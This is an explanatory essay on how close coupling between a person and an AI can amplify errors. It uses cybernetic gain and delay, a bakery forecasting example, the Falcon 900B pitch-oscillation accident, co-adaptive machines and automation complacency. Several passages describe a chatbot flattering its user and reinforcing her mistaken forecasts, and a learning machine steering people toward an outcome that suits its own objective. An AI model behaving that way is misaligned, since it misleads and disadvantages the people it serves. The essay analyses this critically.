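# When close coupling between a person and an AI amplifies errors instead of correcting them

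## What coupling, feedback and control mean when a person works with an AI

A person working with an AI system, such as a chatbot, is part of a feedback loop. The person's message shapes the reply, the reply shapes what the person thinks or does next, and that shapes the next message. Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, has examined such loops since the 1940s. A loop can shrink or enlarge an error on each pass, and the speed of the exchange does not determine which happens.

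Suppose the owner of a small bakery believes she can sell 300 loaves on an ordinary Saturday, a figure she took from the two Saturdays before Christmas. The true figure is about 200. She asks a chatbot to help her plan the baking. It asks which weeks her figure comes from and suggests that she average her till records for the past two months. She does so but only half trusts the result, and lowers her estimate to 240. On Saturday 40 loaves go unsold. She tells the chatbot and settles on 216 for the following week. Her error has fallen from 100 loaves to 40 and then to 16.

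The outcome is different if the chatbot responds to the same first message by accepting 300 as the baseline, remarking that the business has momentum and proposing 320. The owner reads this as a second opinion that agrees with her own. She writes back that demand is evidently heading past 320, and the next plan is for 344 loaves. Her error has grown from 100 loaves to 144 within the same evening.

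Coupling is how strongly, how often and how persistently what one partner does changes what the other does next. It is about equally close in both versions, since the owner takes up nearly everything she reads. The versions differ in the return signal, which opposes the deviation in the first and so tends to shrink it (negative feedback), but adds to the deviation in the second (positive feedback). "Positive" here doesn't mean pleasant, so an owner who fears for her business and receives ever gloomier forecasts is also in a positive feedback loop. The growth factor is the number by which an error is multiplied in one round, 0.4 in the first version and 1.2 in the second. The error grows if this factor is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

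Gain is the size of a response relative to the signal that prompted it. The owner saw 40 unsold loaves and cut her estimate by 24, a gain of 0.6. If she had cut it by 100, her new estimate would have been 140, further from actual demand than the old one, so a loop can push in the right direction and still be unstable. Delay is the time between an event and the moment a response to it takes effect. The chatbot answers in seconds, but customers don't respond until Saturday. In the second version, the owner goes through several rounds of planning in that gap without any new information about bread sales.

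The owner needs feedback control, which is the ability to notice that the joint activity has gone off course, compare it with a goal or with reality, and correct it. In both versions she can read, type and close the window, but in the second she can check her estimate only against the chatbot's enlarged version of it.

*A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (Schrills and Franke, 2026) describes the person, the machine and their joint task with a single loop taken from Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics. A controller perceives a state, compares it with a reference (a goal or standard) and acts to narrow the gap. In the paper's example, a technician at an industrial oven reads the thermometer, compares the reading with a target temperature and adjusts the heat to match. An automatic controller does the same with a sensor and a setpoint. When the two share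 a task, the machine contributes data and the person contributes context that the data lack. In emergency care, software may predict from health records what a patient will need, while the staff know that the patient does not speak the language and will need more. Incomplete, stale or distorted input from either side makes every later step worse. The bakery loop had this problem because the chatbot's only information about demand was what the owner had typed. Its 320 was her own 300 with an increase added, but she counted it as a second source.

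Authors use these words differently. Schrills and Franke use "coupling" for any method of exchanging signals, so a pair either has it or lacks it, but a study of amplification has to treat coupling as a matter of degree. They reserve "integration" for the best possible coupling, while other authors use it for very close coupling, good or bad. Schrills and Franke present their model as a design heuristic that has not yet been validated, so it provides vocabulary but no evidence of how often joint loops fail.

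### Regulated and dysregulated pairs

The most explicit claim that close coupling can turn from a strength into a fault comes from a classification of human–AI pairs in *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares cells, brains, robots and mixtures of these on three conceptual maps, the last of which is for people paired with AI. A pair's position on that map depends on the AI's cognitive complexity, how much feedback control the person has over the interaction, and the depth of the exchange, meaning its richness, bandwidth and persistence.

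In an instrumental pair, the AI is a tool with a small repertoire, such as a robot vacuum cleaner or an expert system. The person chooses from that repertoire and makes the decisions, and can run only as many such tools as they can supervise. In a co-operative pair, the AI has a substantial repertoire of its own, and the partnership lasts only while the two sides' goals and behaviour remain compatible. Language models that serve as collaborators are in this category. Exchange is moderate or low, but delegation already shortens the feedback loops and lets the pair adapt faster than a person with a tool. In an integrated pair, the partners exchange so much that perception, control and decision-making are spread across both. Solé and colleagues have in mind future brain–computer interfaces and people who work very closely with a language model.

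They expect integration to help because short loops and low latency let a corrective signal travel quickly through the whole pair, which makes it more robust when the partners' aims begin to diverge. A bakery owner whose till figures reached the planning software every hour could change the afternoon's baking by noon. The benefit holds for what they call regulated pairs, in which the person can still monitor, interpret and constrain what the pair does. In a dysregulated pair, or "humanbot", the exchange is just as intense but the person's feedback control has weakened, and the loops "amplify errors, dependencies, or delusions rather than correcting them". The possible causes they name are cognitive impairment, emotional imbalance, social isolation, and over-attachment to a language-based AI that supplies constant positive reinforcement.

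A short path speeds up corrections, as the argument from speed holds, but it speeds up errors too. Integration helps only if there is a corrective signal, such as one from the till, a colleague or an objection in the chatbot's reply, and the person acts on it. The listed causes plausibly disrupt different steps in this process. Impairment makes errors harder to notice. Isolation removes the people who would have objected. Over-attachment may make a person who has noticed the error unwilling to press the point. Reinforcement, in the psychologist's sense of reward, is harmful here only when it rewards the deviation; praise for checking the till records would encourage correction.

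Solé and colleagues add that the failure comes from a lost ability to stabilise the interaction and does not require low cognitive capacity in the person. The bakery owner fits this description, since nothing is wrong with her arithmetic. The claim also changes the meaning of "humanbot". *Rise of the humanbot* (Solé, 2017) introduced the word for a person and a learning robot whose memories have become entangled over a long life together. Its main case was a patient with failing memory. The robot talks with the patient, learns the family's stories and the faces in the photographs, and supplies what the patient forgets. Some of the stories are false, and the patient's feelings give some memories more weight than others. The robot stores these distortions, forms associations among them and returns them as reminders. As the illness advances, the patient is less able to check them, and the robot's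 version can become more important.

Solé asked whether this could lead to "runaway amplification" but did not answer. Robots with the necessary abilities did not yet exist, and his suggestion that such a pair might have tipping points extrapolates from simple models of neural networks. He named supervision by close relatives as a safeguard. Without it, the shared memory could drift far from the original person. In control terms, the relatives supply a reference from outside the loop.

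The older paper also helps to explain an inconsistency in the newer one. The 2017 axes were human cognitive complexity, robot cognitive complexity and emotional engagement. The 2026 text has human feedback control as an axis, but the caption under the diagram of human–AI pairs lists human cognitive complexity instead. The caption may be left over from the earlier scheme; the authors do not comment on the difference. It matters because the theory claims that an able person can end up in a dysregulated pair, and only the axes in the text fit that claim. They could place a healthy physicist who has stopped checking what the chatbot tells her close to a patient with dementia. The caption's axes place the two far apart, and none of them measures whether she still checks.

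Even with the right axes, the scheme remains a taxonomy. Solé and colleagues describe their spaces as non-metric. They give no unit for feedback control and no level of exchange at which a co-operative pair becomes an integrated one. People with language models appear in both classes, so nobody can say when the bakery owner would move from one to the other. Their equations cover agency and the spread of ideas among people and language models, but not the boundary between regulated and dysregulated pairs. They cite three press articles from 2025 for real cases of chatbots that reinforced delusions or flattered their users. Their decision to place simple tools under high human control is also open to doubt. They count ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turned the user's key words into questions, among the instruments, yet Solé had recalled in 2017 that many people who used it would not believe they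 were talking with a computer.

The claim that errors grow because a person's feedback control has weakened is circular if growing errors are the only sign of weakened control. Testing it requires a separate measure of control. For example, an experimenter could plant known mistakes in a chatbot's replies, record how many each user catches and how soon, and then check whether the users who catch few are the ones whose own errors grow.

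### What being in control requires

The bakery owner could have stopped at any moment, so saying that she lost control requires a definition of control. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that writing about AI and loss of control seldom gives one. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals that would not come about by themselves, and to reach them reliably. The owner sets the goals. Her oven, till, staff and chatbot are the means of reaching them, and so is she when she does the checking. Control then has four aspects: goals that she can set and reset, a working control loop, a wide enough range of responses, and subgoals that serve the higher goals.

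A person can lose the ability to reset goals while still busily pursuing them. Chin and colleagues describe a traveller, stuck in traffic on the way to the airport, who refuses to change the plan and loses the whole holiday. Goals can also drift, as when someone who watches extreme material online leaves a job to join an extremist group. The bakery owner first aimed to waste little bread. Suppose that twenty messages later she is typing as fluently as before, but the conversation is about a second shop that she has never decided she wants.

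The loop consists of sensing, deciding and intervening. Sensing fails if the owner reads the chatbot's summary of the week instead of the till roll, or if the figures reach her a month late. Deciding can fail even when sensing works. Chin and colleagues give the example of a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker. The equipment amplifies whatever sound it receives, and this produces a howl because the rule makes no allowance for the output coming back as input. An owner who responds to every promising plan by asking for a bolder one follows the same type of rule. Intervening fails when it comes too late or in the wrong place, for example if she cancels the flour order after the lorry has left.

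The idea of variety of response comes from Ross Ashby, who wrote on cybernetics in the 1950s. Under his law of requisite variety, a system needs enough capacity to counter the disturbances it meets. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks variety, and so does a thermostat that takes one reading a year. Chin and colleagues distinguish intrinsic variety, which is what a system could do, from effective variety, which is what it will actually do. The owner could telephone her accountant, ask the assistant who serves on Saturdays or bake a trial batch. If in practice she only rewords her prompt, those options don't add to her effective variety. She may also have too much to check. A chatbot can produce a plan with sixty linked assumptions in less time than she needs to check three of them, and being able to stop the program does not help her find which of the sixty is wrong. Chin and colleagues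 give a similar case from industry, in which a person who oversees an assembly process too complex to follow may become paralysed and do nothing. This outcome is predictable from the way the job was set up.

The last aspect is that subgoals have to serve the goals above them. A courier whose bonus depends on scanned parcels can scan each parcel at the right address and then keep it instead of delivering it. In the bakery, the owner might ask for a forecast that will persuade the bank. That subgoal favours a high number, which conflicts with her goal of wasting little bread if she also bakes by that forecast. Her stop button still works, but she sees no reason to press it because the forecast does what she asked. A chatbot prone to sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy) introduces a similar conflict into the pair.

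Typing, clicking and stopping all belong to the intervening step of the loop. They are useful, since an owner who closes the window on Friday night and goes back to her records will not bake 344 loaves. But someone has to recognise that it is time to stop, and doing so depends on everything else in the framework. Feedback control corresponds to the part of the sensing, deciding and intervening loop that the person runs. A person may have feedback control and still lose control in the wider sense, by steering accurately towards a goal that no longer makes sense.

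Chin and colleagues accept that their four aspects overlap. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 can be classed as a lack of variety, because a rubber seal could not cope with the cold, or as a misalignment of goals, because NASA was under pressure to launch quickly. The bakery's second exchange is just as ambiguous, since one analyst may blame the owner's sensing and another the chatbot's tendency to please. Counts of failures by type would therefore depend a good deal on who does the counting. The framework also doesn't specify how attainable a goal must be or how reliably it must be achieved, so, like the map of human–AI pairs, it helps to locate a weakness but not to measure it. It is more helpful on the question of harm, because it treats control as something a person can lose at one level and keep at another. A batch of 344 loaves wastes some flour and spoils the owner's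 Saturday, but she could lose the business if she relied on the same forecast to sign a lease on a second shop.

### Tight coupling in accident theory

Coupling has another meaning in the study of industrial accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow called a system tightly coupled when there is little slack between its parts. One step follows another quickly and in a fixed order, with few buffers or substitutes, so a failure in one part spreads to the next before anyone can contain it. Perrow expected accidents in tightly coupled systems whose parts also interact in complex ways, such as nuclear power stations. Coupling between a person and an AI instead refers to how much each changes what the other does next.

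Close coupling and tight coupling can each occur without the other. A bakery owner who discusses her second shop with a chatbot every night for months is closely coupled to it. But as long as she signs nothing, there is plenty of slack between the conversation and the bakery, so her beliefs can go badly wrong without affecting the business. Software that converts a forecast directly into flour orders and staff rotas is tightly coupled in Perrow's sense, even if she looks at it only once a month. Combining the two is dangerous because a forecast inflated during an evening's conversation can reach the supplier before the next morning.

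A bakery owner can restore slack, for instance with a rule that no order goes out until Saturday's till figures are in. The rule gives her time to notice an error before it costs her money. But it also lengthens the delay in the loop, and if she adjusts her baking to week-old figures, she is responding to demand that may already have changed.

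## How gain and delay make a correcting loop unstable

A bakery owner who adjusts her baking to week-old sales figures can make her error larger even if each adjustment is in the right direction. If she corrects too strongly given how old the figures are, she overshoots, and she keeps adding to the overshoot until the figures show it. This overcorrection is different from reinforcement, the positive feedback in the case of the chatbot that proposed 320 loaves. A faster exchange can fix overcorrection, but it speeds up reinforcement.

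### Overcorrection

A simple rule for a delayed correction is

e(t+1) = e(t) − k · e(t−d)

where e(t) is the error in round t, k is the gain and d is the delay in rounds. In each round the owner removes a fraction k of the error that existed d rounds earlier. The rule is an illustration, and no real baker would follow it exactly.

Suppose her gain is 0.8 and she starts with 100 loaves too many. Without delay, the error falls to 20, then 4, then 0.8. With a delay of one round, she bakes 100 too many a second time before her first correction takes effect, and then the error goes to 20, −60, −76, −28, 33, 55. She overshoots, but each swing is smaller than the one before. With a delay of two rounds, the swings grow. In the fifth round she is baking 60 loaves too few, but her figures still show 100 too many, so she cuts another 80.

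| Delay in rounds | Gain must stay below | Error at a gain of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 100, 20, 4, 0.8 (no swing) |
| 1 | 1 | peaks of 100, −76, 55, −38 |
| 2 | 0.618 | peaks of 100, −156, 215, −320 |

With a delay of d rounds, the limit on the gain is 2cos(dπ/(2d+1)). This is the smallest gain at which the error can swing forever without growing or shrinking. At that gain, each round advances the swing by an angle of π/(2d+1), so a full cycle takes 4d + 2 rounds, or 2, 6 and 10 rounds for the delays in the table. The error dies out below this gain and grows above it. At a gain of 0.8, the growth factor, averaged over a swing, is about 0.89 with a delay of one round and 1.08 with a delay of two.

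The owner first corrected her forecast with a gain of 0.6, which is safely stable with fresh figures but only just stable with figures two rounds old. If she can't get fresher figures, she can correct less each time. With a gain of 0.4, the forecast settles at all three delays, though more slowly than it does with a gain of 0.8 and fresh figures.

### Reinforcement

For a loop in which the AI's replies feed the error, a second illustrative rule is

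e(t+1) = (1 + a − c) · e(t)

Here a is the AI's reinforcement, the share of the current error that its reply adds in one round, and c is the share that outside evidence removes. The expression in brackets is the growth factor. If a is 0.3 and c is 0.1, the growth factor is 1.2, and ten rounds turn an error of 100 loaves into about 620. If the chatbot is just as agreeable but c rises to 0.4, the growth factor is 0.9, and ten rounds reduce the same error to about 35 loaves.

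The rule has no delay and produces no swings. A record of an owner's estimates would help to tell overcorrection from reinforcement by the chatbot, because overcorrection puts estimates on both sides of the true figure, while reinforced errors stay on one side and grow. The rule also multiplies small and large errors by the same factor, unlike models of belief in which a doubt starts to reinforce itself above a threshold.

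If the owner's figures reach her the same evening, the delay drops from two rounds to zero and a gain of 0.8 becomes safe. Solé and colleagues' argument for short loops fits this case well. But the delay that matters is the time between a loaf going unsold and the order changing. If she revises her plan three times as often while the sales figures take as long as before to arrive, the delay measured in rounds triples and the swings get worse.

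More frequent rounds do not change the sign of a reinforcing signal, but they make the error grow sooner. The sixfold growth takes ten weeks at one round a week and one evening at ten rounds an evening. Outside evidence does not arrive any faster. Suppose each Saturday's till roll removes 0.4 of the error and the owner consults the chatbot once a week. Her growth factor is 0.9, so the error shrinks. If she consults it four times a week, and neither the chatbot's manner nor her respect for evidence changes, the same till roll removes only 0.1 per round, the growth factor rises to about 1.2, and the error grows.

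### Pilot-induced oscillation

Aircraft engineers call overcorrection "pilot-induced oscillation". The pilot's efforts to steady the aircraft make it pitch up and down or roll from side to side. Some engineers prefer "aircraft-pilot coupling" because the older name suggests that the pilot is at fault, when the aircraft may just as well be the cause.

A lagging instrument is enough to start a mild oscillation. Suppose a pilot wants to descend at 500 feet a minute but is descending faster. The pilot raises the nose until the dial reads 500, but because the dial lags, the aircraft is by then descending much more slowly than that. When the dial catches up, the pilot lowers the nose and the cycle begins again.

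Even with perfect instruments, a pilot needs a few tenths of a second to see a deviation and respond to it with the hand. The American engineer Duane McRuer and his colleagues made this reaction time part of their crossover model of the human operator in the 1960s. Its central observation is that people adapt to whatever they are steering. They anticipate more with a sluggish vehicle and smooth their movements with a lively one, so that person and vehicle together behave in much the same way across many vehicles. In the range of frequencies that decides stability, the error shrinks at a rate proportional to the error τ seconds earlier:

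de/dt = −ω · e(t−τ)

This is the overcorrection rule in continuous time, with the crossover frequency ω acting as the gain and τ as the delay. The loop is stable as long as ωτ stays below π/2, about 1.57. With a total delay of 0.3 seconds, the gain can rise to about 5.2 per second. If slow equipment adds another 0.2 seconds, the limit drops to about 3.1. A relaxed pilot may never come near either limit, but one trying to hold an exact attitude just above the runway makes larger and quicker corrections, which can raise the gain to the limit.

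Control surfaces add a delay that grows with the size of the pilot's corrections, because the motors and hydraulic jacks that move the surfaces have a top speed. Suppose a surface can travel 20 degrees a second. It needs half a second to go from 5 degrees up to 5 degrees down, but two seconds to go from 20 up to 20 down, and by then the pilot may have called for the opposite. This added delay can make a barely stable oscillation suddenly turn violent. The speed limit contributed to the 1992 crash of the YF-22, a prototype American fighter. A prototype of the Swedish Gripen had crashed on landing in 1989 with controls that were both oversensitive and slow to respond, which is the most dangerous combination under the formula.

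### Olympic Airways Flight 3838

An accident in 1999 shows how a loop can become unstable when control passes from a machine to a person. On 14 September, an Olympic Airways crew was flying a Greek government party from Athens to Bucharest in a Falcon 900B business jet. The following account comes from the Romanian Civil Aviation Inspectorate's *Final Report on the Accident of the Falcon 900B registered SX-ECH* (2000).

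Hydraulics move this jet's control surfaces, so the pilot doesn't feel the air's resistance directly. A spring mechanism imitates it, and a device called the Arthur unit stiffens the spring as speed rises. The same pull therefore moves the elevator, the tail surface that raises or lowers the nose, less at high speed, where each degree has more effect. During the climb, a warning light marked PITCH FEEL came on. The unit had failed in its soft, low-speed setting. The captain disengaged the autopilot, moved the control column for about ten seconds, judged the forces normal and re-engaged the autopilot. His movements had been too small to reveal the difference, and the checklist didn't explain how to tell which way the unit had failed. Maintenance records listed eight earlier faults with the same light since 1995, and the crew thought the indicator was faulty.

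During the descent, the jet's speed rose from 240 to 332 knots. The manufacturer's list of equipment that may be out of order limited flight with a failed unit to 260 knots, but the flight manual for Greek-registered aircraft had no such limit.

The cockpit voice recorder had not worked, so investigators reconstructed the next few seconds from flight data, the autopilot computers' memory and the crew's statements. As the jet neared 15,000 feet, the crew probably entered a new target of 5,000 feet while the autopilot was already preparing to level off. The autopilot reverted to holding the jet's current nose-down attitude. The captain seems to have expected the jet to level off, and he eased the column back to help it. The autopilot trimmed the tail nose-down to counter his pull, as it would have done for a gust. He felt the column grow heavier and pulled harder. The captain and the autopilot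 were now each correcting a deviation that the other was producing, and the forces built up for three or four seconds while the jet's path hardly changed.

By then the column was moving faster than the autopilot's safety monitor allowed, so the first of the autopilot's two computers disconnected. The second took over after about 0.2 seconds. In between, the column lost roughly 10 dekanewtons of resistance, about the weight of a ten-kilogram load, while the captain was still pulling it, and the nose shot up. He pushed forward and overpowered the second computer, which disconnected about half a second after the first. He was now flying by hand at 332 knots with a column set for low speed. He had also been supervising rather than flying, which causes its own difficulties, but the investigators traced the start of the oscillations to the sudden loss of resistance.

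Over the next 24 seconds the jet pitched up and down ten times. The load on it ranged from +4.7 to −3.26 times the force of gravity, beyond its manoeuvring limits of +2.6 and −1. Passengers without seat belts struck the ceiling and the furniture, and seven of them died.

The failed feel unit made the gain too high. In the first swing the captain applied a force of up to 12 dekanewtons and moved the control to 14 degrees. The investigators calculated that the same force would have moved it only about 4 degrees with a working unit. He was applying force as if the column were stiff, so the aircraft responded several times more strongly than it should have. The swings lasted 2.4 seconds on average. In the crossover model a swing of constant size lasts four times the delay, which would put the total delay here at about 0.6 seconds. This estimate is rough because the model describes steady tracking,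 not a violent upset.

The crew recovered because their actions lowered the gain. They reduced thrust during the oscillations, and as the jet slowed, each degree of elevator had less effect. Below about 240 knots the captain began to regain control, holding the column steadily back instead of reversing it with every swing. The oscillations faded over the following minute. In certification flights of the same type with this fault, at a higher speed than the accident flight, oscillations had died away as soon as the test pilots let go of the controls. The aircraft was stable on its own but became unstable when the pilot tried to hold it level. The tests had found no risk of undamped oscillation, but a test pilot who knows about the soft column can choose to fly gently.

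The investigators named four causes: poor assessment of the risk from feel-unit faults, the crew's overriding of the autopilot, inappropriate control inputs at high speed with the unit failed, and unfastened seat belts. They did not list a control surface reaching its speed limit as a cause. They found that the autopilot had worked as designed, but that its design allowed an unfavourable trim when a pilot overrode it. Habit may explain the override. The captain had 2,213 hours on the Boeing 737-400, whose autopilot yields to pressure on the controls and stays engaged, but only 270 hours on the Falcon, whose autopilot resists and then disconnects.

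AIN's *Manufacturers fingered in Greek Falcon 900 upset* (2007) reports that the airline, which did not accept that the crew was to blame, sued the manufacturer, Dassault, over alleged errors in the aircraft and its flight manual. The airline also blamed the autopilot for a similar upset in the United States on 9 October 1999. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Dassault Falcon 900B N523AC, Saturday 9 October 1999* lists the official probable cause of that upset as the copilot's improper use of the autopilot while levelling off, but adds that neither the autopilot's manual nor the aircraft's explicitly warned against overriding the autopilot by hand. Two crews within a month had acted as though they could safely do so, which suggests that the design encouraged the mistake even if the equipment was sound.

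Reducing the gain, the delay or the surprise at handover lowers the risk of pilot-induced oscillation. After the Falcon accident, the French authorities imposed the 260-knot limit on jets with a failed feel unit, which keeps the gain down. Dassault reminded pilots that, to change the autopilot's target, they should hold down a button on the control wheel while moving the aircraft, so that they and the autopilot don't push against each other. In 1974 a prototype of the F-16 fighter began to oscillate during a fast taxi test, and its pilot took off to save it. Its engineers then reduced the roll gain of the flight computer. Faster actuators shorten the delay, as does an instrument that responds to the trend as well as the present value, because it lets the pilot start a small correction early.

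### Machines that learn while the user learns

The Falcon's controls had fixed rules, even if one of them had failed. A machine that learns from its user changes its rules while the user is still learning them. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, studied this kind of co-adaptation with a game simple enough that they could calculate the possible outcomes in advance.

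Chasnov and colleagues ran three experiments, each with 20 new participants from an online recruitment service, in sessions of 10 to 14 minutes. Each participant moved a cursor left or right and tried to keep a bar on the screen as small as possible. The height of the bar showed the participant's cost, which depended on the cursor position and on a number that the machine chose and the participant never saw. The machine also had a cost to reduce, but the two costs were lowest at different points.

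In the first experiment, the machine shifted its number towards the cursor position by a fraction α of the gap at each update. The researchers tried α at 0, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, twice each, in 40-second trials. At 0, the machine's number stayed fixed at −0.2, and people also settled near −0.2. This is a Nash equilibrium, a point at which neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. At 1, the number copied the cursor at once, so moving the cursor moved both quantities together, and people settled near 0.2, where their cost is lower. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one side (here the person) leads and the other follows. Faster adaptation by the machine helped the user and, by the published cost formula, left the machine no worse off.

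In the other two experiments, the machine adjusted its policy, a rule that sets its response to each cursor position. It tried slightly different policies in pairs of 20-second trials and updated after each pair, ten times in total. In the second experiment, it estimated how people's choices changed with its own and adopted the best response to that estimate. The outcome moved towards a point that was better still for the person and worse for the machine. In the third experiment, it measured which of two policies better met its objective and adjusted in that direction, and people ended up near the outcome that was best for the machine.

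| What the machine adjusted | Predicted resting point (person, machine) | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.2, −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Its number, at the fastest rate | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Its policy, from an estimate of the person's responses | 0.28, 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Its policy, by trial of its own cost | 0, 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

The costs in the table follow from the formulas that Chasnov and colleagues published. In the third experiment, the person's cost at the resting point is a fifth higher than with a machine that simply copied the cursor, though still well below the cost of playing against a machine that never adapted. Participants still found the lowest bar available to them at each stage, so the higher cost did not come from carelessness. The machine's policy determined which bars were available. To do this, the machine needed to observe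 only people's movements and its own cost, not work out what they were trying to achieve.

All this happened in a stable loop. Chasnov and colleagues report that behaviour converged to the values they had predicted, which is unsurprising given the formula for the first experiment. That formula is the overcorrection rule without delay, where α is the gain and the gap between machine and cursor is the error. While the person's hand is still, the machine can overshoot only if α exceeds 1 and diverge only if α exceeds 2, and the largest α in the experiment was 1. So the study provides good evidence about where a stable pair settles, but little about how a pair becomes unstable. The evidence for the exact resting points is uneven. In the second experiment, the shift was statistically significant for the policies but not for the positions. In the third, the final policies differed from the predicted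 ones, although the machine's cost function was close to its minimum.

The machine's learning rate is again a possible source of trouble in work on muscle-signal interfaces. Madduri, Yamagami and colleagues tested 14 people on such an interface in *Predicting and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*. Samuel Burden, of the cursor experiments, and the neural engineer Amy Orsborn led the work. Gillam (2026) describes the task in *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*. Participants wore a strip of electrodes on the forearm and tensed their muscles to keep a cursor on a target. A decoder, the algorithm that turns muscle signals into cursor movement, kept adapting while they learned to use it. The decoder and the participant had the same goal of following the target, whereas the machine in the cursor game had a rival goal.

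Madduri (2024), in *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, reports that people's tracking improved and that their performance did not depend on which decoder they started with. The decoder's learning rate did affect performance, and the wrong rate could disrupt co-adaptation. A plausible reason is that the decoder changes the mapping from muscle to cursor just after the user has learned it. Varying a penalty on the decoder's "effort", roughly how strongly it acts on the signals it receives, changed the users' effort but not their tracking performance. Two user-decoder pairs can therefore perform equally well while one user works harder, and a score for the joint task would not show this difference.

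*A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces* (De Santis, 2021) found in simulations that, for a given speed of user learning, a fairly broad range of interface learning rates made control most efficient, and that co-adaptation brought the pair to a stable state sooner. *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Merel, Pianto and colleagues, 2015) showed mathematically that, under its assumptions, co-adaptation cannot beat the best possible fixed decoder combined with the best possible learning by the user. Co-adaptation is still appealing in practice because designers seldom know the best decoder for a particular person beforehand. When they do have a good one, freezing it removes a source of instability with little loss of performance.

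### From steering to conversation

Some control engineers already treat language models as parts of a feedback loop. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys designs for power grids, vehicles and groups of robots in which a model sets goals every few seconds or minutes while a conventional controller keeps the equipment steady from one millisecond to the next. It treats the model's response time as delay and its false outputs as a disturbance of limited size. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) adds that an AI which both adapts its settings and switches between strategies can destabilise a loop that would tolerate either activity alone. It therefore derives joint limits on the speed of adaptation, the frequency of switching and the delay. Both papers concern physical equipment with AI in its controls, and neither models a person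 talking to a chatbot.

The arithmetic of growth factors still applies to a person and an AI if a researcher can measure the error. Researchers also need to study the pair as a whole, since a stable aircraft and a competent pilot can form an unstable loop. As the cursor game shows, an exchange with any adaptive partner may become calm and predictable because it has settled at a point that suits the machine's objective better than the person's.

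Du and Chan's treatment of false outputs carries over less well to a chatbot that echoes its user. Suppose the bakery loop has a growth factor of 0.4 and the chatbot adds a random mistake of up to 10 loaves in each round. The owner's error can never settle above 10/(1 − 0.4), or about 17 loaves, because her corrections keep shrinking the earlier mistakes. Du and Chan offer a guarantee of this general form as a design template, provided the model's error stays within limits, and they stress that formal stability proofs for such systems are still largely missing. An echoing chatbot breaks that condition because the error it adds is a share of the user's own and grows with it, so the 17-loaf limit no longer holds.

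Delay also means something different in the two settings. A pilot's stick, instruments and aircraft form one circuit, and saving a tenth of a second anywhere in it makes the loop easier to stabilise. In a conversation, a quicker reply does not speed up the correction of a false belief if the user is still waiting for outside evidence. For some beliefs, such as those about a secret plot or the user's own destiny, that evidence may never come. A pilot also cannot overlook a load of 4.7 times gravity, whereas a user's belief can drift a long way without causing discomfort. Beliefs have no agreed unit or zero point either, so a growth factor of 1.2 for a belief would depend on the questionnaire used to measure it.

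The Falcon's oscillations could die out with nobody at the controls because the airframe tends to return to steady flight on its own. A chatbot user can let go by closing the conversation, which sets a to zero and leaves a growth factor of 1 − c. If outside evidence removes a tenth of the error per round, the growth factor falls from 1.2 to 0.9 and the error starts to shrink. If the user meets no outside evidence, c is also zero and the error stays the same size.

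## Why people miss the errors of a system they supervise

To correct an automated system's error, a supervisor has to notice a sign of trouble, judge whether the system is wrong, decide to intervene, and act before the harm is done. The chances of success at these steps multiply, so a supervisor who succeeds nine times in ten at every step corrects about two errors in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). One who succeeds seven times in ten corrects fewer than one in four. The overall chance also can't exceed the chance at the weakest step, so an alarm that makes people notice every fault helps little if a fault takes a minute to diagnose and does its damage in ten seconds.

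Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, describe an imaginary night shift on an understaffed surgical ward. Alarms have sounded all night, most of them for nothing, and a nurse relies on an AI dashboard to tell her which ones matter. The dashboard rates one patient as low risk, so she moves on. The software has missed that his heart rate has been rising slowly for several hours. She finds out minutes later, when his oxygen level plunges, and she manages to stabilise him. The rise was visible on his chart the whole time. She may not have looked at the chart, or she may have looked and trusted the rating over her own reading. She may also have doubted the rating but hesitated to leave her other patients, and reached him only after the collapse had begun.

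### Noticing that something is wrong

People are bad at watching for rare events. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) cited vigilance experiments showing that even highly motivated people can effectively watch a display where very little happens for only about half an hour. Plant designers add alarms to help, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm has failed. Some managers make operators keep a log to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

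An automatic controller may also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a cooling pipe slowly clogs, the controller opens the valve a little further each hour, and the temperature stays on target until the valve is fully open. The operator sees a steady reading until it is too late for a small correction.

Sometimes people cannot catch a system's errors however closely they pay attention. Engineers install a computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more variables, then ask a person to check that its decisions are correct. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Someone who asks a language model to summarise 500 documents is in much the same position. She can tell whether the summary reads sensibly, but not whether it leaves out the one document that matters, unless she reads the documents herself.

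Psychologists call it "complacency" when people monitor a machine less closely than its failures warrant. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed experiments on it in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). In a typical experiment, participants track a moving target and manage fuel by hand while an automatic system watches the engine gauges and occasionally misses a fault. They catch fewer of these faults than people who watch the gauges themselves. The effect appears mainly when other tasks compete for their attention, and people who have only the gauges to watch do much better. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it.

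One explanation involves a positive feedback loop. A person who skips a check on a reliable machine usually comes to no harm, so she skips the next one more readily. As she checks less, she discovers fewer of the errors that can sharply reduce her trust.

Some of this neglect is reasonable. Suppose a tool is wrong once in 200 answers and each answer takes three minutes to check. A person who checks everything spends ten hours for every error she finds. If an undetected error would set her back only an hour, she is right to stop checking, and calling her complacent blames her for a sound decision. If it could kill a patient, the ten hours are well worth it. Checking is harder to sustain with a more accurate tool, because at one error in 2,000 answers she would spend a hundred hours to find each one.

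### Judging whether the machine is wrong

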